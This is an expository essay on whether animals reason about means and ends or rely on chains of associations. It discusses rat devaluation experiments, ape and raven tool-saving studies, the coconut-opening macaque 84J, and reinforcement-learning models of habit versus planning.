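Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, agree that human and animal minds differ deeply, but they think the difference runs deeper than language or culture can explain. They accept that animals learn about and act on relations they can perceive, but think only people also reason about relations between relations. For example, a young child can see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its kennel, although the two pairs look nothing alike. The same ability would let people think about causes they can't perceive, such as forces and beliefs.

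Penn and colleagues' opponents include Tomasello and Rakoczy (2003), who guessed that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would have cognitive skills not very different from an ape's. Penn and colleagues must hold that such a child would still represent relations in a distinctively human way.

Much of Penn and colleagues' opening case concerns tests of whether animals understand "same" and "different". In the harder version, an animal sees a pair such as AA and must choose BB over CD, or sees EF and must choose GH over JJ. Apes, baboons and pigeons have passed tests of this kind. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal could pass by choosing the display that looks about as varied as the first one, without needing a concept of sameness that it could use elsewhere.

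An experiment by Fagot and colleagues (2001) supports this reply. Two baboons and two people learned the task with displays of 16 icons, either all alike or all different. When the experimenters reduced the sample to two icons, the people did as well as before. So did the baboons when the two icons were the same, but they fell to chance when the icons were different. Entropy, a standard measure of variety, is 4 bits for 16 different icons, 1 bit for two different icons and 0 for any number of identical icons. So two different icons are much harder than 16 to tell from identical ones if the animal goes by variety, but no harder if it judges whether the icons are the same.

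The baboons' failure is good evidence about how those two animals solved the task, but much weaker evidence that no other animal can reason about relations between relations. Even if no other animal can, that doesn't settle which animals are capable of means-end reasoning. To shake a tree for ammunition, a primate has to combine the fact that shaking brings down apples with the fact that apples repel predators. Each fact relates an action or object to its effect, and the primate doesn't have to notice that the two relations are alike. Reasoning about relations between relations would help it more with analogies, such as working out from the apple tree that it could get stones by kicking a loose bank. People may therefore have a powerful addition to means-end reasoning that other animals lack, even if some of those animals have a simpler form of means-end reasoning.

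### Tomasello: goal-directed choice in stages

Tomasello himself offers the strongest contrast to a late origin. In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), he describes four forms of agency that appeared in succession on the way to humans. Ancient vertebrates, for which he uses lizards as a model, pursued goals and monitored whether their actions were achieving them. Ancient mammals could also simulate different actions before choosing one. Ancient great apes added an understanding of causes and some ability to reflect on their own decisions. Humans then began to form joint goals and regulate themselves by shared norms.

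This differs considerably from the view he and Josep Call took in 1997. Papineau cites them as doubting that non-human primates ever use what they know about an intermediate cause to devise new ways of bringing it about. If mammals were already comparing imagined actions, means-end reasoning is far older than the five million years or so that Papineau allows for distinctively human abilities. It would also have begun with the kind of imagination that Papineau thinks could evolve only after imitation.

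Tomasello explains each new form of agency as a response to unpredictability. Natural selection cannot prepare an animal for every situation it will meet, so some animals evolved to have goals and decide how to pursue them. For lizards, the unpredictability comes from the insects they hunt. For mammals and apes, it comes increasingly from competitors in their own group, and for early humans, it came from the partners they depended on for food.

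His earliest stage doesn't amount to means-end reasoning as defined here. A lizard that corrects its course until it catches an insect needs feedback, but it may have only one way of using what it knows about chasing. By Hurley's somewhat higher standard, an intentional agent can try another means to the same end when the first fails. But an animal could meet this standard either by working out what the second means will do or by just running through responses that have worked before.

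Unpredictability also favours planning only sometimes. An insect's path is different every time, but the lizard faces the same kind of problem each day, and a habit of turning towards the insect may work well. Planning is more useful when familiar things combine in new ways, which happens more often in a social group than in hunting insects. An ape may know every member of its group well and still have to decide what to do when two former rivals support each other for the first time.

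## Do animal experiments show reasoning or linked associations?

Even if that ape chose its allies well, an observer couldn't tell how it had chosen, because nobody has a full record of what a wild ape has seen and done. Experimenters have a much fuller record for laboratory rats. Anthony Dickinson has used experiments on rats to argue that some animals act on knowledge of what their actions bring about. His results are the best evidence that means-end reasoning is much older than humans. Papineau accepts the results but thinks linked dispositions can explain them.

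### Dickinson's two criteria

A rat that presses a lever for food seems to want food and to know that pressing brings it. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, hold that an action should be explained this way only if experiments show that it depends on a belief about what the action causes and a desire for the result. An animal with the belief should act less once the action no longer affects whether the result occurs, and an animal with the desire should act less once it no longer wants the result.

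To test for the desire, experimenters make the food unattractive after training, a method called outcome devaluation. They give no food during the test. Otherwise, a rat might press out of habit, find that the food now disgusted it and learn to stop, and the experimenters couldn't tell what it had known beforehand.

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) gave hungry rats one food for pressing a lever and another food regardless of what they did. They then taught one group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. In a test without food, the rats averse to the earned food pressed less than the controls. Later tests confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference. The result was the same whether the rats had received the two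 foods on separate days or alternately within each session.

Stimulus-response conditioning can't easily explain this. On that account, the reward strengthens the link between the lever and pressing but leaves no record of what the reward was, so a new aversion to the food should not affect pressing until the rat presses and gets the food again.

*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a common version of the test that uses two actions with different rewards, such as pressing a lever for pellets and pulling a chain for sugar solution. The experimenters let the animal eat its fill of one reward and then offer it both actions. Each animal serves as its own control, because a general drop in hunger should reduce both actions.

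To test for the belief, experimenters weaken the connection between action and reward. The usual measure of this connection, as *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* sets it out, is

Δ*P* = *P*(outcome | action) − *P*(outcome | no action)

Suppose that food arrives in 20 per cent of the ten-second periods in which a rat presses, and never otherwise. Δ*P* is then 0.2. If the experimenters add free food in 20 per cent of the periods without a press, Δ*P* falls to 0. The rat still gets food after pressing as often as before, so if it only counted how often pressing and food went together, it would have no reason to stop. But rats do stop pressing, as Papineau and Sterelny both accept.

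Free food might also distract an animal or keep it near the place where food arrives. *Controlling one's world* describes a design that deals with this. Experimenters trained marmosets, which are small monkeys, to earn two kinds of juice with two different actions. They then gave the monkeys free juice, either the kind they were earning or the other kind. The marmosets responded less when the free juice matched the earned juice than when it didn't. Free juice was available in both conditions, so distraction alone is a poor explanation.

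Dickinson needs both criteria because an animal can meet one without the other. Hurley gives the example of a rat that approaches a place where food usually arrives. The rat approaches less if the food becomes unattractive, but it keeps approaching even when doing so cancels the food, an arrangement psychologists call an omission schedule. The dog that comes to the sound of a bell would probably do the same, which is a good reason not to treat its approach as planned, no matter how new the cue is.

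Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal came before food, and pecked at the signal. The bird was then put on an omission schedule, in which pecking cancelled the food. The signal stopped predicting food, and the bird gradually stopped pecking. Food then followed the signal again, and the pecking resumed. The pigeon went through two full cycles in 40 trials. Defenders of a more generous view of animal minds can reply that an animal might keep a mistaken belief if it still gets food some of the time, as Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff suggested about chicks that got food on about 30 per cent of occasions. The pigeon's cycles count against this explanation, because the bird went back to pecking after not pecking had brought food.

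### The thirsty rats

Neither criterion requires an animal to combine things it learned on separate occasions. Dickinson and Dawson's experiments of 1988 and 1989 come closer to requiring this. The experimenters trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one for dry food pellets and the other for sugar solution. In Papineau's description, which this section follows, the chain supplies the sugar solution. Both rewards relieve hunger, but only the solution relieves thirst. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty and tested them with the lever and chain, which now delivered nothing.

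Thirsty rats favoured the chain only if they had already drunk the sugar solution while thirsty, with no lever or chain present. They could have drunk it before or after learning to pull the chain. Exposure to the sugar solution alone was enough, but exposure to plain water during thirst was not, so the rats had to learn about this particular drink.

No rat had ever relieved its thirst by pulling the chain, which makes this a strongly novel action. Dickinson proposes that the rats learned in training that pulling the chain brings sugar solution, learned separately that sugar solution quenches thirst, and put the two together.

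Even a reasoning animal has to drink the solution while thirsty before it knows that the solution is good for thirst. Heyes and Dickinson point out that an experimenter who left out this drinking experience would find that thirst made no difference and would wrongly conclude that the rats were not acting on a belief and a desire. A shift from thirst to hunger can change rats' choices without special experience. Rats that had learned while thirsty to work for sugar solution and salt water favoured the sugar action as soon as they were hungry. They may have gained the relevant experience during training, because thirsty rats eat less dry food and so tend to become hungry as well.

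People need this kind of learning too. The LessWrong essay *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* retells Dickinson's story about a holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon in the afternoon, then drank too much wine and was sick in the evening. The next morning he went looking for more watermelon, felt nausea only when he got close to the stalls, and gagged when he put some in his mouth. When he set out, he could reason about how to get watermelon but hadn't yet learned that he no longer wanted it.

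### Papineau's explanation, step by step

Papineau agrees that the rats draw an inference, but he denies that they need sentence-like records to do it. He addresses the obvious difficulty that the pellets and the solution were equally good to a hungry rat, so a disposition to do whatever relieves hunger wouldn't preserve the information that the chain produced one and the lever the other.

1. In training, sugar solution regularly comes before relief from hunger. By secondary reinforcement, the rat comes to want sugar solution itself.
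2. Getting the solution now satisfies this want and rewards what the rat has just done. The rat becomes disposed to pull the chain when it wants sugar solution.
3. The rat drinks the solution while thirsty and links it with relief from thirst. Thirst now arouses the want for sugar solution.
4. In the test, thirst arouses the want, and the want triggers pulling the chain.

The second and third steps can happen in either order, as the experiments require. The same explanation covers outcome devaluation. An aversion to a food weakens the want for it, which makes any action that depends on this want less likely.

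So the results from the thirsty rats don't show whether the animals have explicit general information or linked dispositions. As Sterelny's caution about rats implies, an animal could meet both of Dickinson's criteria and still use what it knows about a lever only for pressing it.

Dickinson later moved closer to an associative account. In *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, de Wit and Dickinson (2009) argue that associations can capture the psychology of belief and desire. In one kind of associative theory, the thought of a goal brings to mind an action that has produced it. In another, the thought of a possible action brings its result to mind. Papineau's second step resembles the theory that starts from the goal. The theory that starts from the action is closer to means-end reasoning as people usually picture it, because the animal can evaluate the result before acting.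 But the two could produce the same behaviour in a rat with one lever and one chain.

### A test that would separate them

Papineau's explanation depends on the rat wanting the solution during training. If the rat didn't want it, getting it wouldn't reward pulling the chain, and the rat would acquire no disposition to pull. An experimenter could therefore test this explanation by using an outcome that the rat doesn't want during training.

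Suppose that pulling a chain sounds a tone, and that rats pull it no more often than a chain that does nothing, which shows that the tone isn't rewarding. The experimenter then repeatedly plays the tone just before food arrives, while the rats have no access to the chain. Finally, the rats get the chain back, with the tone switched off so that it can't reward any new pulling. A rat that has stored the fact that the chain produces the tone can use this fact now that the tone predicts food. On Papineau's account, the rat has no disposition to pull the chain for the tone, so making the tone attractive should have no effect on how often it pulls.

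Rats that explored an empty maze and later quickly found food in it had stored general information about places before they had any use for it. The tone experiment would test whether rats can also store such information about what their actions produce. If they did pull the chain, Papineau's explanation of the thirsty rats would look much less likely to be complete. A defender of associative learning could still suppose that the rats had linked pulling with the tone without any reward, but that link would itself be general information stored before it was useful.

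Blaisdell and colleagues (2006) tested a related ability in rats. The rats learned that a light came before a tone and that the same light came before food. When they later heard the tone, they looked for food, as if they took the tone to mean that the light had been on. They looked for food less when their own lever press produced the tone, as an animal should if it understands that it caused the tone itself and that the light is therefore irrelevant. Rats trained with a different causal arrangement didn't show this difference. The result is impressive, but pressing a lever can also get in the way of searching for food, so the main evidence for causal understanding is the comparison between the two arrangements.

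### Do rats have one goal or several?

In a 1992 study, Bernard Balleine trained rats to press a lever for food, which they had to open a flap to reach. He found that a change in hunger affected the two actions differently. Rats trained when hungry and tested when full, with no food delivered during the test, pressed the lever often but rarely opened the flap. Rats trained when full and tested when hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often.

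If hunger gave the rats a single goal of getting food, and they chose both actions as means to it, hunger should have affected both. Instead, a rat with no appetite for the food behind the flap kept working to make it available. The smell of food at the flap may explain some of this, although the same essay reports that later work confirmed that an action's closeness to eating had an effect.

A contrasting experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge shows how quickly a need can sometimes change behaviour. They used rats that had never been short of salt and so had never experienced it as a relief. A stick came out of the wall just before a device squirted extremely salty water into the rats' mouths, and the rats came to avoid the stick. The experimenters then injected the rats with drugs that made them feel severely deprived of salt. The next time the stick appeared, the rats went straight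 to it and gnawed it, without having received any more salt water.

*incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* proposes that rats have two ways of valuing future outcomes. Innate circuits respond to predictions of bodily events such as the taste of salt, but these predictions fade over a few seconds or steps. A learned estimate of value works over longer gaps, but the rat has to learn separately how that value depends on thirst or hunger. This explanation fits the results with the stick, the flap and the chain. It also suggests that rats lack a single explicit goal that every action can draw on. That doesn't mean they can't reason, since a person's knowledge of what he wants can be just as patchy, as the watermelon story shows.

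### Does practice turn action into habit?

The evidence is mixed on whether a heavily trained rat fails a devaluation test that a lightly trained one passes. Many accounts of habit imply that it should, because they say an animal first works for an outcome and, after enough practice, just responds to the lever.

Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues (1995), in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for pellets and tested them when less hungry. The rats pressed less only if they had already eaten the pellets in that less hungry state. After longer training, eating the pellets while less hungry no longer had any effect. A second study traced this change to the many extra pellets the rats had eaten while hungry, not to their extra practice with the lever. In a third study, the rats ate more pellets while less hungry, and the effect returned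 even after long training. Even when the pressing had looked like a habit, it had still depended on how much the rats wanted the food, but that desire had become harder to change.

Rescorla and Colwill (1985), in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*, also found that long practice does not always produce habit, so the amount of practice alone is a poor guide to whether an action is habitual.

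Devaluation also tends to reduce pressing more when food depends on the number of presses than when it depends mainly on time. If one press in ten produces a pellet, a rat that goes from 10 to 20 presses a minute doubles its food from one pellet a minute to two. If a pellet instead becomes available, on average, one minute after the rat collected the last, and the rat presses at random moments, the same increase in pressing raises its food only from about 0.91 pellets a minute to 0.95. In the second case the rat has little evidence that pressing faster brings more food, and it is more likely to press from habit.

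An animal's failure on these tests is hard to interpret, because a rat may press a lever out of habit in one experimental setup and for the outcome in another. Experiments on people with obsessive-compulsive disorder also suggest that someone can know what an action does and still not act accordingly.

### How old is this ability?

Rats meet both of Dickinson's criteria, and marmosets meet at least the one about the action's effect. The ancestors of rodents and primates separated more than 60 million years ago. If rats and marmosets inherited their sensitivity to an action's effect from a common ancestor, it is at least that old, which would fit Tomasello's early date.

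But two kinds of mammal are a small sample, and the ability could have evolved separately in each. Tests on reptiles, fish and a wide range of birds would provide better evidence of when the ability evolved. If distantly related groups all passed, either a very old common origin or frequent independent evolution would become likely. The test that Papineau and Heyes proposed for quail would have added to this evidence. Until researchers distinguish explicit information from linked dispositions, an early date applies only to acting according to an outcome's present value and the action's effect on it. Explicit general information could be much more recent.

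### Apes and ravens that save tools

Some researchers think apes and ravens can simulate a future situation and prepare for it, which would take more than a rat needs to choose between a lever and a chain. Mulcahy and Call reported in 2006 that orangutans and bonobos save tools they will need later. Kabadayi and Osvath reported in 2017 that ravens do as well as apes at a similar task.

*What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) describes both designs. The apes first learned to get a reward from an apparatus by inserting a tube or by using a hook to reach a bottle. Then, with the apparatus blocked, each ape chose between the useful tool and three useless objects, and had to leave the room. After a delay, it could return and use what it had taken. The ravens learned to drop a stone into an apparatus and to give a bottle cap to a person in exchange for a reward. They also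 spent five minutes with the useless objects, which gave them the chance to learn that these earned no reward.

| Animals and task | Trials | Delay | Correct by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apes, tube | 16 | 1 hour | 25% |
| Apes, tube | 12 | 14 hours | 25% |
| Apes, hook | 16 | 1 hour | 25% |
| Ravens, stone or cap | 14 with the stone, 36 with the cap | 15 minutes | 25% |
| Ravens, with a small immediate reward also on offer | 14 with each | 15 minutes | 20% |
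| Ravens, stone or cap | 6 with each | 17 hours | 25% |

In a further test, the ravens could use the object without waiting. In a further ape test, the apes received the reward when they returned, without using the hook. This test is hard to compare with the other ape tests because it used two new animals.

Critics have objected that most planning studies in birds test species that store food, such as jays, on food-storing tasks. These birds may have specialised memories that don't reflect any general ability to plan. Experiments with tools and bottle caps answer this objection well because they don't involve storing food. The other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that every animal had learned before the test that the useful object leads to a reward, so it could choose correctly just because it liked that object best.

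Lind simulated both studies with a model that has two kinds of memory. One holds *v*, the value of doing a behaviour *B* in a situation *S*. The other holds *w*, the learned value of the situation itself. When *B* in *S* leads to a new situation *S′*, the model changes both:

change in *v* = *a* × (*u*′ + *w*′ − *v*)

change in *w* = *b* × (*u*′ + *w*′ − *w*)

Here *u*′ is the inborn value of *S′*, *w*′ is its learned value, and *a* and *b* are learning rates. The learned value *w*′ acts as secondary reinforcement. The model usually selects the behaviour with the higher value but sometimes selects others.

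In an invented example, the reward is worth 10, both learning rates are 0.2 and everything else starts at zero. On the first training trial, the apparatus gains a value of 2 because reward follows it. On the second, taking the tube gains a value of 0.4 because it leads to the apparatus, which is now worth 2. After five trials, taking the tube is worth about 2.6. In Lind's choice rule, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to *e* raised to the product of the option's value and a constant that sets how much the animal explores. With that constant at 1 and three useless objects worth nothing, the chance of choosing the tube rises from 25 per cent before training to about 33 per cent after two trials, 49 per cent after three and 82 per cent after five. The animal chooses the tube more often because it has learned the tube's value, without picturing the future.

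An animal that values a tool enough can also choose it over a small immediate reward without a separate capacity for self-control. Lind's simulations reproduced key patterns within and between the studies. He concludes that associative learning might fully explain the results.

The simulations leave out some of what made the tasks difficult. They go straight from taking the tube to meeting the apparatus, but a real ape had to spend an hour or a night elsewhere in between. The values learned beforehand can explain why the ape picked up the tube, but it is harder to explain how that choice became connected with a reward the next day. Lind also points out that programs using associative learning now beat people at chess and Go, and finds it paradoxical that animal researchers think so little of it. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the best-known of these programs also use the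 rules of the game to search through possible sequences of moves, which is much closer to planning than to conditioning.

### What the simulation can't explain about rats

Lind's equations don't predict what rats did in older experiments. In the equations, the value of pressing a lever changes only when the animal presses and something follows. Suppose that a simulated rat learns to press for a food and then acquires an aversion to it away from the lever. The food is now worth less, but the stored value of pressing doesn't change. In a test with no food, the simulated rat should therefore press as much as one with an aversion to some other food, but Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed less when the aversion was to the food they had pressed for.

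So at least some rats have more than this model includes. Papineau's linked dispositions would explain their behavior, because the desire for a particular food is part of what triggers the action. So would a link between the action and its outcome.

The same test would be worth running with ravens. The birds would get one food for using the stone and another, equally liked food for using the bottle cap. Before choosing an object, each bird would eat its fill of one of the foods, and the experimenters would need to keep its appetite for that food low until it could use the object. A bird that relies on values stored in training should choose as it did before, while a bird that considers the outcome should choose the object that gets it the other food. Choosing that object would rule out Lind's explanation in its present form, though linked wants could still explain the choice.

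### How far chaining can go

Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016) present the model in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* and argue that it can learn the best behaviour in a wide range of natural circumstances. It learns by chaining, Skinner's term for building a sequence of behaviour link by link. *Social learning through associative processes* adds that, with suitable inborn tendencies, the model can produce tool use, self-control and sensible reactions to unexpected events.

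Chaining and inborn tendencies both greatly reduce the number of tries an animal needs to learn a sequence of actions. An animal with ten behaviours can combine them into 10,000 sequences of four. If only one of these brings food, trying whole sequences at random will take thousands of attempts. But if the animal starts one step from the food, it needs about ten random tries to find the last action. The situation just before the food then becomes rewarding, so the animal can learn the previous step in about ten more tries, and all four steps in about 40. If inborn tendencies limit the animal to trying three of its behaviours in such a place, there are only 81 possible sequences, and it may find the whole chain even without starting near the end.

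Lind therefore suggests looking for differences between species in range of behaviour, curiosity, motivation and attention. A chimpanzee that likes to handle sticks will discover more uses for them than an animal that ignores them, even if both learn in the same way. He complains that researchers often test only the simplest kind of association and, when it fails to explain the behaviour, reject associative learning altogether.

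Like any habit, a chain of associations is quick to use but tied to one reward, whereas freely combining facts requires searching among many possible sequences. Chaining is therefore a strong alternative to reasoning as an explanation for long, intricate behaviour that an animal repeats. It is a much weaker explanation when an animal uses an old fact for a new purpose on its first attempt.

### One monkey and its coconuts

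Tool use in the wild and in captivity often looks like means-end reasoning. New Caledonian crows, rooks and great apes have used one tool to obtain another. But experimenters often put the tool an animal could reach near the one it couldn't, so the animal might have dislodged the out-of-reach tool by accident. Many also trained the animal in stages, which is well suited to building a chain of associations.

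A macaque known as 84J is a good case because apparently nobody trained him. Comins and colleagues (2011) observed about 1,000 rhesus monkeys on an island with plenty of coconuts, but only 84J could open them. He carried a coconut to a concrete dock, the hardest and flattest surface on the island, and threw it down with a distinctive toss. Marc Hauser, who co-wrote the report, was also the original source of Papineau's story about coconuts and the camp fire.

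Philosophers have proposed fuller conditions for instrumental reasoning than Dickinson's two. The animal must bring about an intermediate state that it doesn't value for its own sake, and do so because it represents that state as making a difference to its goal. It must understand that this connection holds whether or not the animal itself is involved. It must also be ready to change its behaviour if the connection changes, and perhaps be sensitive to how good its information is. None of this requires language, since a mental map of causes could represent these connections instead.

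For each condition, there is some evidence that at least one species meets it. Rats in Blaisdell's experiments seemed to distinguish different causal arrangements. Dolphins and rhesus monkeys have chosen an easier task with a smaller reward over a difficult one when their performance became unreliable. But these findings come from different species, and they don't show that any one animal meets all the conditions.

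84J's journey looks like a step towards a goal because a coconut lying on a dock has no obvious value in itself. Secondary reinforcement could also explain it, if carrying coconuts there has regularly led to food and so made each stage of the journey attractive. Comins and colleagues allow that he may have learned by trial and error, which is easy to believe in such a large colony. If each of the 1,000 monkeys had a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting on the method by luck, there would be about a 63 per cent chance that at least one would do so. That 84J is the only one is therefore not evidence of special insight.

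The monkey's behavior after his first success would be more informative than how he achieved it. Experimenters could cover the dock with thick matting and let him feel how soft it was when he wasn't holding a coconut. If he then took his next coconut to another hard surface without first trying the dock, he would be using a fact about hardness that his old routine didn't require. Experimenters could also let him watch a coconut fall by itself onto rock and break, at a place he had never used. A monkey that only repeats what has worked would have no reason to bring his next coconut there.

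## When does planning beat habit? Evidence from models and simulated animals

As long as the dock stays hard and 84J wants coconut, his routine works as well as any plan would. Planning could evolve only where it outperformed routines by enough to make up for the brain tissue and time it requires. Researchers have looked for such circumstances in computer models, where they can set what information each simulated animal has and how it chooses.

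Most of these models compare two methods from reinforcement learning, the theory of how an animal or a program can learn actions that bring reward. Under model-free control, the method in Spurrett's example, an animal picks actions by their stored values. Under model-based control, it stores what each action leads to and works out the values when it needs them. Researchers usually treat the first method as a model of habit and the second as a model of planning.

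### A fork in the path

Suppose an animal comes to a fork. The left path leads to a clearing, where it can climb a tree and get fruit, or dig and get nothing. The right path leads to a stream, where it can drink, or dig and get nothing. When the animal is hungry, the fruit is worth 10 to it and the water 4.

A planner works backwards from the ends of this small tree. The best it can do in the clearing is 10 and the best it can do at the stream is 4, so it goes left. In symbols, the value of action *a* in situation *s* is

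*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) × max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)

*T* is the probability that the action leads to situation *s′*, "max" means the value of the best action available in *s′*, and the sum covers every situation that might follow. If the left path led to the clearing only 80 per cent of the time and to the stream the rest of the time, going left would be worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4, or 8.8.

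After many trips made while hungry, an animal that runs on habit will have stored the same two numbers for the fork, 10 for left and 4 for right, but not where each path leads.

One day the animal is thirsty instead, so water is worth 10 and fruit only 2. The planner puts the new values into the old tree and goes right on its first trip. The other animal still has 10 stored for left. If each experience moves a stored value halfway towards the value of what the animal finds, this animal corrects itself as follows.

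| Thirsty trip | Stored value of climbing afterwards | Stored value of going left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 3.5 |

The value of going left falls below the 4 stored for going right only after the fifth trip, so the animal first turns towards the water on the sixth. The first trip doesn't change the value of going left, because the animal reaches the clearing before it finds out how little the fruit now helps. On a longer path, the fruit's lower value would take more trips to affect the value of going left.

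The planner has this advantage only when the goal is new in that place. An animal that had often been thirsty at the fork could have stored separate values for thirst, and it would turn right just as quickly. The planner also has to know already that water is good for thirst, just as Dickinson's rats had to learn that their sugar solution was.

### When stored values are more reliable

If nothing ever changed, stored values would eventually match the values that planning gives. Because things do change, the two can disagree, and an animal that can use both methods has to decide which to trust. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the brain uses whichever method gives the less uncertain estimate of an action's value.

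Each method has its own source of error. A planner uses experience efficiently, because one new fact about the clearing immediately affects the value of everything that leads there. But searching a large tree is demanding, so a real brain has to take short cuts, and Daw and colleagues assume that each step of the search adds some error. Looking up a stored value adds almost no error, but stored values are slow to reflect new experience, as the table shows, so they may be out of date. The model also assumes that the world can change without warning, so old experience gradually loses its relevance and neither method's estimates ever become fully certain.

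A simulated rat had to press a lever to release food and then enter a food tray to get it. Early in training, planning was more certain than stored values. After long training, stored values became more certain for the lever press, which is two steps from the food, but planning remained more certain for entering the tray, which is one step away. When the simulated rat had two actions that earned two different foods, planning remained more certain even for the first step, because the same amount of experience had to cover more situations and actions. That would explain why Rescorla and Colwill's rats still responded to devaluation after long practice.

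The result depends heavily on the assumption that planning introduces error. Without that error, stored values would have no advantage after long training, because that advantage comes from avoiding the extra step of search. So the model shows only that if planning is error-prone in animals, habit should take over for well-practised actions far from their reward, in simple and fairly stable surroundings.

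Daw and colleagues also reinterpret the thirsty rats. They suggest that drinking the sugar solution while thirsty mainly makes a rat's planning system more certain, which lets it prevail over habit. The usual view is that the rat has to drink the solution while thirsty so that its planning system can learn the drink's new value. Daw and colleagues predict that a rat with damage to its habit system would not need the drink. If they are right, that would count against Papineau's explanation, because on his account thirst arouses the want for sugar solution only after the rat has linked the two.

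### When thinking is worth the time

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, treat planning as slow instead of inaccurate. In their model the planner always knows the true value of an action, but working it out takes time in which the animal could have been earning rewards. The animal should therefore deliberate about an action only if

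*V* > *R* × *t*

where *V* is what it can expect to gain from learning the action's true value, *R* is the reward it has lately been earning per second and *t* is how long the thinking takes.

New information is worth something only if it could change the choice. Suppose an animal knows that one action is worth 10, while another is equally likely to be worth 4 or 12. The second action is worth 8 on average, so the animal would choose the first. If it found out that the second was worth 12, it would switch and gain 2; if it found out that the second was worth 4, it would gain nothing. The expected gain from finding out, *V*, is therefore half of 2, or 1. If thinking takes two seconds, an animal that has been earning 0.3 a second forgoes 0.6 by thinking, which is less than *V*, so thinking is worthwhile. At 0.8 a second it would forgo 1.6, so it should act at once. Once practice has shown the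 animal that the second action is worth between 7 and 9, nothing it could find out would change its choice, so *V* is zero.

The model explains why practice produces habit and why reaction times grow with the number of options. It also explains why an animal with two equally good options keeps deliberating, since even a small correction could change its choice. Much as the model predicts, rats in a T-shaped maze pause at the junction early in training and look from one arm to the other before choosing, and they do this far less after long practice.

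The two models lead to different predictions about a well-trained rat that is getting very little reward. Keramati and colleagues should expect it to start planning again, because it would miss almost no reward while it thinks. Daw and colleagues have no reason to expect this, because a low reward rate doesn't make a long search more accurate.

Keramati and colleagues' rule has a weakness that matters more for evolution. The animal estimates *V* from its stored values, so a change that those values don't yet reflect can't prompt it to think. Keramati and colleagues give the example of a person who has just received verbal instructions. The instructions improve the planning system's estimates but leave the habit system's confidence unchanged. The rule works well only where such changes are rare, which is where planning is least useful.

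People seem to plan more when planning earns them more reward. In a widely used experiment called the two-step task, a player picks one of two spaceships, arrives at one of two planets and picks an alien there, whose payout drifts over time. In the version that *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control* describes, each ship reaches its usual planet 80 per cent of the time and the other planet the rest of the time. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reports that the original task gives planners no real advantage, and that people planned more in a new version that did. But the new version also had ships that always reached the same planet, and losses as well as gains. Either feature might have prompted people to plan without considering whether planning was worth the effort.

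Planning can bring little benefit even in a task that seems designed for it. Suppose the best alien on one planet pays out 60 per cent of the time and the best on the other 40 per cent. The better ship reaches the better planet 80 per cent of the time, so choosing it gives a 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56 per cent chance of a payout. Picking a ship at random gives 50 per cent. Perfect knowledge of the whole tree therefore adds six percentage points, and less if the player has to keep working it out. Planning is worth more when actions lead reliably to their outcomes and the outcomes differ a great deal.

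Both arbitration models describe how an animal that already has both methods should choose between them. Neither model includes the resources needed to grow and maintain a planning system, or simulates a population over generations. They bear on evolution only indirectly, by suggesting that an animal whose circumstances nearly always favoured habit would gain little from being able to plan.

### Prey that look ahead

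In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) studied how planning affects survival. They simulated a prey animal crossing a 15-by-15 grid to reach safety while a predator hunted it. The predator moved about one and a half times as fast as the prey. Three-quarters of the time it headed straight for the prey, or for where the prey seemed likely to be, and otherwise it moved at random.

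A planning prey imagined its own moves and the predator's replies, chose a move, saw what happened and planned again. Mugan and MacIver varied how many imagined situations it could examine before each move, from 1 to 5,000. Safety was at least fourteen moves away, but even 5,000 situations allowed the prey to look only about six moves ahead, because four directions at each move give 4,096 possible sequences of six moves.

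Prey that relied on habit picked a complete path that had worked before and followed it to the end without changing it. They returned more often to the paths that worked well. All the paths came from the successful escapes of the best planners, so both kinds of prey began with equally good solutions.

The first simulations imitated open water, with nothing to hide behind. The prey could see between one and five cells ahead, and planning more deeply improved survival most for those that could see furthest. But habit did about as well as the deepest planning at every range of vision, because the successful escapes were so alike. The prey kept to the edges of the grid, as many real animals do when frightened. Seeing further made deep planning more useful for finding this route, but prey that already knew it didn't need to plan.

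The second set imitated land, with obstacles that blocked both movement and sight. Mugan and MacIver generated 200 maps with ten levels of clutter. Planners survived significantly more often than animals relying on habit at middling levels of clutter, but not in the nearly open maps or the most cluttered ones. By their formula for clutter, obstacles filled roughly 8 to 15 per cent of the cells in the middling maps.

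Scattered cover gives the prey several possible escapes, and which one works depends on what the predator does next. Planners in these maps hid behind obstacles, moved back and forth to stay out of sight and lured the predator in the wrong direction. A prey following a fixed path might walk into a predator that had gone the other way round. In open maps there is one good route whatever the predator does, and in very cluttered maps there are few routes to choose from.

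Planning's advantage depended on vision as well as cover. In the maps with the most varied escapes, when Mugan and MacIver restricted the prey's vision to one, three or five cells, planners stopped hiding and did no better than prey that acted on habit with unrestricted vision. A prey that seldom sees the predator has to plan against all the places where it might be, and the move that is best on average can be fatal given where the predator actually is.

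Mugan and MacIver also simulated a prey animal that followed habit in cells with few connections to the rest of the map and planned only when entering or crossing well-connected areas. It survived about as often as one that planned all the time. This makes planning easier to evolve, provided the animal has some simple cue for when to start.

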